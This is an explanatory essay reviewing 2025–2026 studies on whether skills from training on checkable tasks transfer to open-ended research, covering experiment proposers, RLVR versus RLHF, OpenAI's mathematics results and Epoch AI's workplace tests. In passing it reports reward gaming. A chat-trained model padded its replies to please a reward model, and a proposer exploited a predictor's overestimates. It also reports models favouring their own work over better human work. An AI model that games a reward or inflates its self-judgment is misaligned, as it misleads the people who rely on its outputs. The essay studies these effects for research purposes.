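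The proposer's training caused the decline, since the predictor had not changed. A proposal can get a high rating because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. Once the proposer almost always makes the good changes, the differences between its proposals' ratings probably come mostly from the predictor's mistakes, so the higher-rated of two proposals is often the worse one.

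A change to how much text NanoChat reads before each weight update shows how this happened. The original 100 results contained no example of this change. The predictor gave it a reward between 0.7 and 1.25, when its real value was about −1.46. Without corrections, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change grew from about 30 percent to 79 percent by step 64. In the corrected version, Lin and colleagues ran seven such proposals after step 16, and five made the model worse. The predictor then lowered the change's reward to −1.66, and the share fell to 8 percent.

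Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals with both sets of records to check that the added results had improved the predictions. At step 96, accuracy was 46 percent with the original records and 61 percent with the updated ones.

The choice of experiments to run also mattered. When Lin and colleagues corrected the predictor with randomly chosen proposals, the autoregressive average was 10.84 instead of 17.06. One of these experiments replaced part of an OLMo-3 model's attention mechanism and happened to improve the result by 1.43 percent. The predictor then overrated the change, so the proposer included it in 53 percent of its proposals for held-out OLMo-3 tasks, where it lowered the score by 16.4 on average.

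Still, most of the gain did not depend on corrections during training. A predictor given 200 results at the start and none afterward gave an average of 14.76.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, found a similar need for correction in agents that write complete machine-learning programs for Kaggle contests. On held-out contests, a 9-billion-parameter agent's leaderboard percentile was 9.6 before training, 18.8 after training with every program run for real, and 16.1 after training on predicted results alone. Running about 10 percent of the groups of attempts for real, and using those results to correct the other predictions, raised the percentile to 21.6 with less than a third of the computing time. In theory, the corrected method should at best match real execution, so its 2.8-point lead over it may partly be luck.

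### Reusing results without training

A model can also carry knowledge from one research setting to another through its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,653 real experiments in nine environments. It shares several authors with the proposer study, so the two studies are not independent.

In each of eight rounds of a simulated research project, 16 new candidate changes to a small OLMo-3 recipe became available, and a predictor (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) picked three to run. Giving the predictor 244 past results from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8 percent, compared with starting from no results. Giving it 244 results from other environments raised the best gain by 11.6 percent, nearly three quarters as much.

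The figures average five simulated projects, and the other environments were not all very different from the target. They appear to include a slightly larger OLMo-3 model, whose results should be especially useful. A broader test used each of five environments in turn as the target and compared the predicted ranking of candidates with the real one. Adding results from the other four environments raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation rose for every target, but for two of them the confidence interval for the increase includes zero. All five environments involve training autoregressive models from scratch, so the test does not measure transfer between more different tasks, such as from pretraining to making a finished model run faster.

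Results from other environments can also mislead. NanoChat's default recipe already uses Muon, an optimizer with orthogonalised momentum. A simple statistical method that copies the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve NanoChat by 0.018 bits per byte, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made NanoChat worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, given no past results, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. Knowing whether a change suits the current recipe matters as much here as knowing that it has worked before. The successes-only SFT model did worst on this family.

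### Real experiments and a narrower range of ideas

Running every proposal removes the predictor's errors but creates a different problem. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to suggest improvements in two environments. In one, the ideas should help a small model learn mathematics through reinforcement learning, and the reward is the small model's accuracy. In the other, they should speed up the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter model, and the reward is 1 divided by that model's final loss. Another model writes the code for each idea, and an idea whose code fails to run earns 0.

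The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in the mathematics environment and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pretraining, but the best reward in each batch showed no clear upward trend. By the end of the pretraining run, 119 of 128 ideas were versions of two suggestions, up from 51 at the start. One replaces a standard normalisation step with another, and the other averages the weights of several saved copies of the model. The proposing model's reasoning also became shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, so the reward favoured simple ones.

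Most of the rise in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246, could come from more ideas working, without any of them beating the default pretraining recipe. The default would earn about 0.307, so if every working idea only matched it, the share of working ideas would have to grow from 63 to 80 percent to produce that rise. With failures counted as 0, the average idea after training was still worse than no change. A larger share of working ideas is useful to an engineer, but a researcher usually needs one very good idea more than many safe ones.

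Lin and colleagues' proposer also narrowed its range. On autoregressive tasks, the gap between its best and average proposal in a set of four shrank from 19.3 to 6.3, but its best proposal improved from 11.39 to 23.40. The best of four is easier to raise than the best of 128, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The bonus for unusual changes may have helped, although Si and colleagues saw no clear gain in short trials from penalizing similar ideas. The variety of tasks may also have helped. Si and colleagues used one unchanging prompt per environment, so a single safe idea could win every time. Lin and colleagues used 40 tasks, so an optimizer that helps OLMo-3 but harms NanoChat could not win on all of them. Si and colleagues did not test whether their model's ideas would work at larger scales or on other data, so their experiment does not measure transfer.

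### Learning to carry out experiments

In both of those studies, another model wrote the code. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (*ML-AutoResearch*, 2026) instead trained student models to edit a program, run it, fix errors and submit a better version themselves. GPT-5 invented machine-learning tasks for them, each with a starting program, a scoring script and usually a real dataset. From 1,000 topics they got 555 working tasks. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks, and they trained students of three sizes with SFT on 17,000 of its better trajectories.

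| Student | MLGym, before and after | MLAgentBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.911 to 0.963 | 0.000 to 0.101 |
| 8B | 0.892 to 0.973 | 0.044 to 0.215 |
| 14B | 0.929 to 0.984 | 0.126 to 0.420 |

MLGym and MLAgentBench are collections of machine-learning tasks, and higher scores are better. MLAgentBench is the better test of transfer because the training tasks ran inside MLGym's scaffold. All three student models improved on MLAgentBench, though their scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.21 after training. Leakage is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Cai and colleagues found no eight-word sequence shared between the training and test descriptions, and only six of the 555 training tasks were even moderately similar to a test task.

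Much of the improvement on MLGym came from producing valid results more often. The 8B model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 after, and the 14B model went from 29 to 38. On the eight tasks where the 14B model had already produced a valid result every time, training improved its average on five and worsened it on three. Cai and colleagues say their method teaches a model to run and refine experiments but does not directly train it to explore or find new ideas.

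This helps explain why SFT worked here and failed for Lin and colleagues' proposer. A trajectory shows how the teacher responded to an error or a poor score, and a student can reuse that response in another project, whereas a past proposal shows only what someone tried. The same difference would explain why selecting successes had opposite effects in the two studies. Selection gave Cai and colleagues their best training set because a successful trajectory contains the steps that led to success, which a successful proposal does not. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the studies also differ in the amount of data and the strength of the teacher.

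The students also did well at tuning the training of a small language model, a task much closer to Lin and colleagues' experiment. Their first suggestions improved bits per byte by about 5 percent over the baseline. This is a single task, but it suggests that practice on generated projects can help with choosing settings as well as with coding.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more distant test in *Frontis-MA1*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with SFT and reinforcement learning to draft, improve, debug and combine machine-learning programs, scoring each program by running it. They then tried the model on ten problems from published scientific papers, such as predicting the effects of changes to a protein. In the same search scaffold, the trained model matched or beat the best published result on seven problems and the untrained model on five. A difference of two problems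 could easily be chance, and a better scaffold had helped the untrained model more, raising its count from two problems to five.

The reward in *Frontis-MA1* measures how well a finished program performs, which is little indication of whether a line of research is promising or worth more computing time. The paper concludes that its system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas to pursue.

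## From problems with checkable answers to open-ended research

Most of the rewards described so far came from a program that checked an answer, ran tests or measured a loss. No program can settle whether an essay is persuasive or whether a research question deserves a year's work. Controlled experiments on transfer between these two kinds of task exist only for small models and short tasks, mainly chat and writing. For the strongest models, whose developers disclose little about training, the evidence is indirect.

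### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers usually train models for conversation with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and its scores replace the checking program. RLHF therefore differs from RLVR in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

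| | Reward for a correct final answer | Reward model scores the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a known answer | Mathematics; mixed subjects | Mathematics; mixed subjects |
| Open-ended chat prompts | Impossible, as there is no answer to check | Chat |

Each of the five runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same algorithm, with 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The mixed subjects were mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history. The reward model had no reference answers, even for the mathematics problems.

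In the results below, the mathematics and science column shows the average of five benchmarks, and the code column shows the average of two. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's reply to one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics and science | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 39.4 | 51.3 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
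| Mathematics | Correct answer | 45.3 | 72.0 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed subjects | Correct answer | 44.1 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 45.4 | 69.4 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 45.5 | 67.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 46.3 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat helped with mathematics and science as much as training on mathematics did. Only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the model can hardly have learned much of either from them. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and training on 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. Both results suggest that the training drew out abilities the model already had or taught it a way of answering.

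Yin and colleagues argue that the model reasons better after chat training, because the share of MATH500 problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent, while format errors were rare throughout. But their reasoning errors include replies that repeat the same few characters or merely restate the problem, so the share would also fall if the model had only learned to finish its answers properly.

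They also compared pass@k on 90 competition problems from AIME. The chat-trained model led the base model by 4.0 points with one attempt and by 3.4 points, or three problems, with 32. On the 2026 exam, the only one held after Qwen3's release, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems within 32 attempts, the mathematics-trained model solved 9, and the chat-trained model solved 8. These differences are too small to show that the base model was better, but they don't support the idea that training added new mathematical ability.

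In the other direction, training on mathematics problems with checkable answers produced 45 percent of the chat run's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 percent of its gain on Arena-Hard. Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to end its responses. The untrained model hit the length limit on a quarter of the Arena-Hard prompts, and the mathematics-trained model on 3 percent. Most of the gain came early, with the AlpacaEval 2 score at 27.2 after five passes through the mathematics problems, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. General-Reasoner, a released model trained from the same base on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3.

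A model that can already hold a conversation gives a better test. Yin and colleagues repeated the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, correct answer | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Mixed subjects, correct answer | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Here, mathematics training with checked answers produced 17 percent of the chat run's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 6 percent of its gain on Arena-Hard. As with the zebra puzzles in the domain experiments, most of the apparent transfer disappears when the starting model can already answer.

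The effects of the prompts and the reward also depend on each other. Compared with the run on mathematics and checked answers, switching to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and switching to mixed subjects added 5.2. Doing both added 17.9, nearly twice the sum. Training with a reward model can do little to improve explanations if the prompts only call for a number, and checking answers does not reward a good explanation on any prompt.

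The size of the measured difference also depends on the judge. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, the chat run leads the mathematics run by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead is 13.0 points, and the chat run's own score falls from 61.2 to 21.9. Both judges rank the chat run higher, but its score of 61.2 mostly reflects similar preferences in the reward model and the first judge.

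### Writing after training on checkable tasks

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, tested models on both writing and chat. One model was UniReason, which Huan and colleagues had trained with RLVR on mathematics alone. The table compares four models built on Qwen3-14B-Base. WritingBench scores are out of 10.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | WritingBench |
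|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniReason | Mathematics | 76.9 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| General-Reasoner | Checkable questions in many subjects | 76.5 | 50.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Alibaba's own assistant training | 86.3 | 63.6 | 7.2 |
| General-Zero | Checkable questions and chat | 89.3 | 65.0 | 8.5 |

UniReason kept its ability to follow instructions after mathematics training, but it scores close to the minimum on writing. Such a low score alongside an ordinary Arena-Hard result suggests a systematic problem, such as very short texts, more than bad prose. Zeng and colleagues give no scores for the untrained base model, so we can't tell from the table whether mathematics training harmed its writing or just failed to improve it.

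Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with and without chat prompts in the mixture. After 450 steps, the two versions were within about a point of each other on mathematics, science and general knowledge. On Arena-Hard, the version trained with chat prompts scored 84.8 and the version trained without them scored 71.5. They conclude that training only on checkable tasks does not transfer effectively. Their comparison shows only that it works less well than training that also includes chat prompts, because a score of 71.5 could still be far above the base model's.

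Chat prompts alone did not work for them. The model gave answers with little or no reasoning, or inflated its replies to please the reward model, and they stopped the run after about 150 steps. Even in the mixed training, they had to penalise answers much longer than the reasoning before them. If y is the length of the answer minus the length of the reasoning, in tokens, the penalty is

R = 0 for y ≤ 512, (512 − y)/1536 for 512 < y ≤ 2048, and −1 for y > 2048.

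Under the length penalty, an answer 1,280 tokens longer than its reasoning loses half a point before weighting. Yin and colleagues trained on chat alone without any such penalty and had no collapse. They capped replies at 3,072 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 24,576, which may be why padding became a problem only in the Zeng study. Padding doesn't raise the score a checking program gives, so mixing in mathematics may help partly by making the reward reliable for much of the training.

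### From olympiad problems to open problems

Judging a chat reply takes a minute, while a research project can take months and go wrong at many points. Neither study tested anything that long. The evidence on longer work comes from frontier models, the most capable ones their developers have.

In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, The Decoder reported. Former medallists graded its written proofs. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner with no training specific to the olympiad. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team of three favoured general techniques over specialised ones and used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. In August 2025, Noam Brown, one of the three, said that the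 model was also OpenAI's best for competitive programming. The company entered it, unchanged, as part of a group of models in the International Olympiad in Informatics, where the group outscored all but five of 330 human contestants.

This shows that one set of weights can excel at both mathematics and programming, but not that mathematical training improved the programming. A general-purpose reasoning model has very probably been trained on both, and one "not trained on olympiad tasks" may still have been trained on a great deal of other mathematics.

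In the same interview, the team described a humbling gap between contest problems and mathematical research. OpenAI's models crossed much of that gap within fourteen months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The company then began training another internal model on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven days later, it published that model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The solution came with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The short interval suggests that the training built on an existing model.

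On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the newer model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The paper found complete Lean proofs for 42 percent. OpenAI has said that some results without a formal version could have problems. Within four days of posting the manuscripts, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

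The prompting matters because a scaffold could have supplied much of the ability. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars. That rules out the swarms of thousands of agents that OpenAI had used before. Most of the ability therefore seems to be in the model itself rather than in an elaborate search around it.

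Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One of them, the most striking in the collection, is a proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function control how the prime numbers are spaced. Before this proof, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where the question was open.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the system an "internal frontier model" and says the company wants to release it to scientists. This suggests a general model, but the announcement does not describe its training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that the results are therefore almost no evidence of ability outside mathematics. He writes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. He is right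 that we cannot tell which from the manuscripts. Solving problems in most areas of mathematics shows at most transfer within one checkable domain, and it shows that only if the training left some of those areas out.

The manuscripts also cover only part of a mathematician's work. OpenAI supplied the problems, so the model did not have to choose which questions were worth asking. A correct proof also settles an open problem even if its ideas are old. Leech and colleagues point out, for example, that the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which was enough to prove an unprecedented theorem.

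### Research work at Epoch AI

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's jobs. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. None of the models reached that standard on any task.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Benchmark scores therefore leave out something that matters for this work. The companies may train differently for open-ended tasks, though neither discloses how, or one model may better suit one organisation's habits.

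The models did best where the job was most clearly defined. For example, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Training on problems with checkable answers tends to correct different weaknesses. A model that stops at its first attempt at a program will often fail the tests and lose the reward, but it won't fail a test by stopping at the first reasonable interpretation of some data.

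Models can get better at choosing ideas when their choices are scored. Lin and colleagues' proposer learned to suggest better machine-learning experiments because a predictor rated each suggestion. Epoch AI's result may therefore reflect the lack of the right reward rather than an inability of models to learn to choose.

That reward is hard to supply, though. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so developers who use a model to judge open-ended work would reward the faults it shares with the model being trained. Lin and colleagues could correct a mistaken predictor by running an experiment, but to correct a model's judgment of research, developers need expert readers, who are slow and expensive, or must wait to see which projects turn out well.

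### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail.

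The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal, so it isn't direct evidence about transfer to open-ended ones. It does show that a model can speed up research without being able to run it. If people pick the question, divide the work into pieces with clear goals, and judge the results, models can do the pieces without their skills having to transfer to open-ended work.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of AI's effects. If the chasm is real, scores on checkable tasks will increasingly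 overstate what a model can do alone.

### Three readings of the gap

The same gap could mean that the skills do not transfer, that they transfer with a delay, or that people grade open-ended work against a different standard. These explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | No transfer | Delayed transfer | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model further, on checkable tasks only | Open-ended work stays the same | Open-ended work improves later | Open-ended work improves at once, but still falls short of a professional's |
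| Grade single attempts at both kinds of task against professional work | A large gap that persists | A gap that closes as each model's open-ended skill catches up | Little or no gap |
| Let experts pick the best of many open-ended attempts | Still well below the standard | Below it at first, closer with later models | Often meets the standard |

The base models that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics improved sharply in chat, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of transfer. A lack of transfer is more plausible for models that can already converse, as frontier models can, since the Llama assistant gained almost nothing in chat from training on problems with checkable answers. The lack of a checkable answer may not be the only obstacle, because mathematics training also brought little benefit in law, finance and medicine, where the tests did have right answers. Claude Fable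 5.2's score of 82 percent at Epoch AI is not evidence of transfer, because its training may have included plenty of open-ended work.

If open-ended skill trails checkable skill by a fixed delay, the gap between them grows when progress speeds up, even if skills transfer as well as before. For example, if a model's open-ended skill always equals its checkable skill of a year earlier, and checkable skill rises 10 points a year, the gap is 10 points. If the pace doubles to 20 points a year, the gap grows to 20. Delayed transfer is therefore compatible with both METR's estimate and the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

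The move from olympiad problems to open problems within fourteen months is weak evidence of a delayed benefit to open-ended work, because it took place inside mathematics and OpenAI may have trained directly on research problems in the meantime. The small experiments also show little sign of a delayed benefit. Chat scores levelled off during mathematics training, and using 46 times as many checkable questions did not raise them further. Open-ended skills could still catch up if models that are good at code help researchers build better training for open-ended work. That progress would come from new training, which developers would have to keep funding in each new field.

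Different standards certainly explain some of the contrast. About 234 of the 4,000 mathematics problems ended in a full solution, so a grader who gave credit only for full solutions would report a score of 6 percent. Nobody judges the manuscripts that way, because the failures matter little and Lean can confirm many of the successes. Epoch AI's standard was stricter about completeness, since its graders had to count every weak report. But its tasks were far easier, because its employees do them routinely, while no human who tried the mathematics problems had solved them.

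At Epoch AI, the models tended to miss what was important and misjudge which work was better. A stricter standard would also lower scores, but it would not favour one kind of mistake. Letting a model try many times would help only if something else could recognise the best attempt. A proof checker can often do that in mathematics, but in open-ended research it takes the same judgement that the models lacked.
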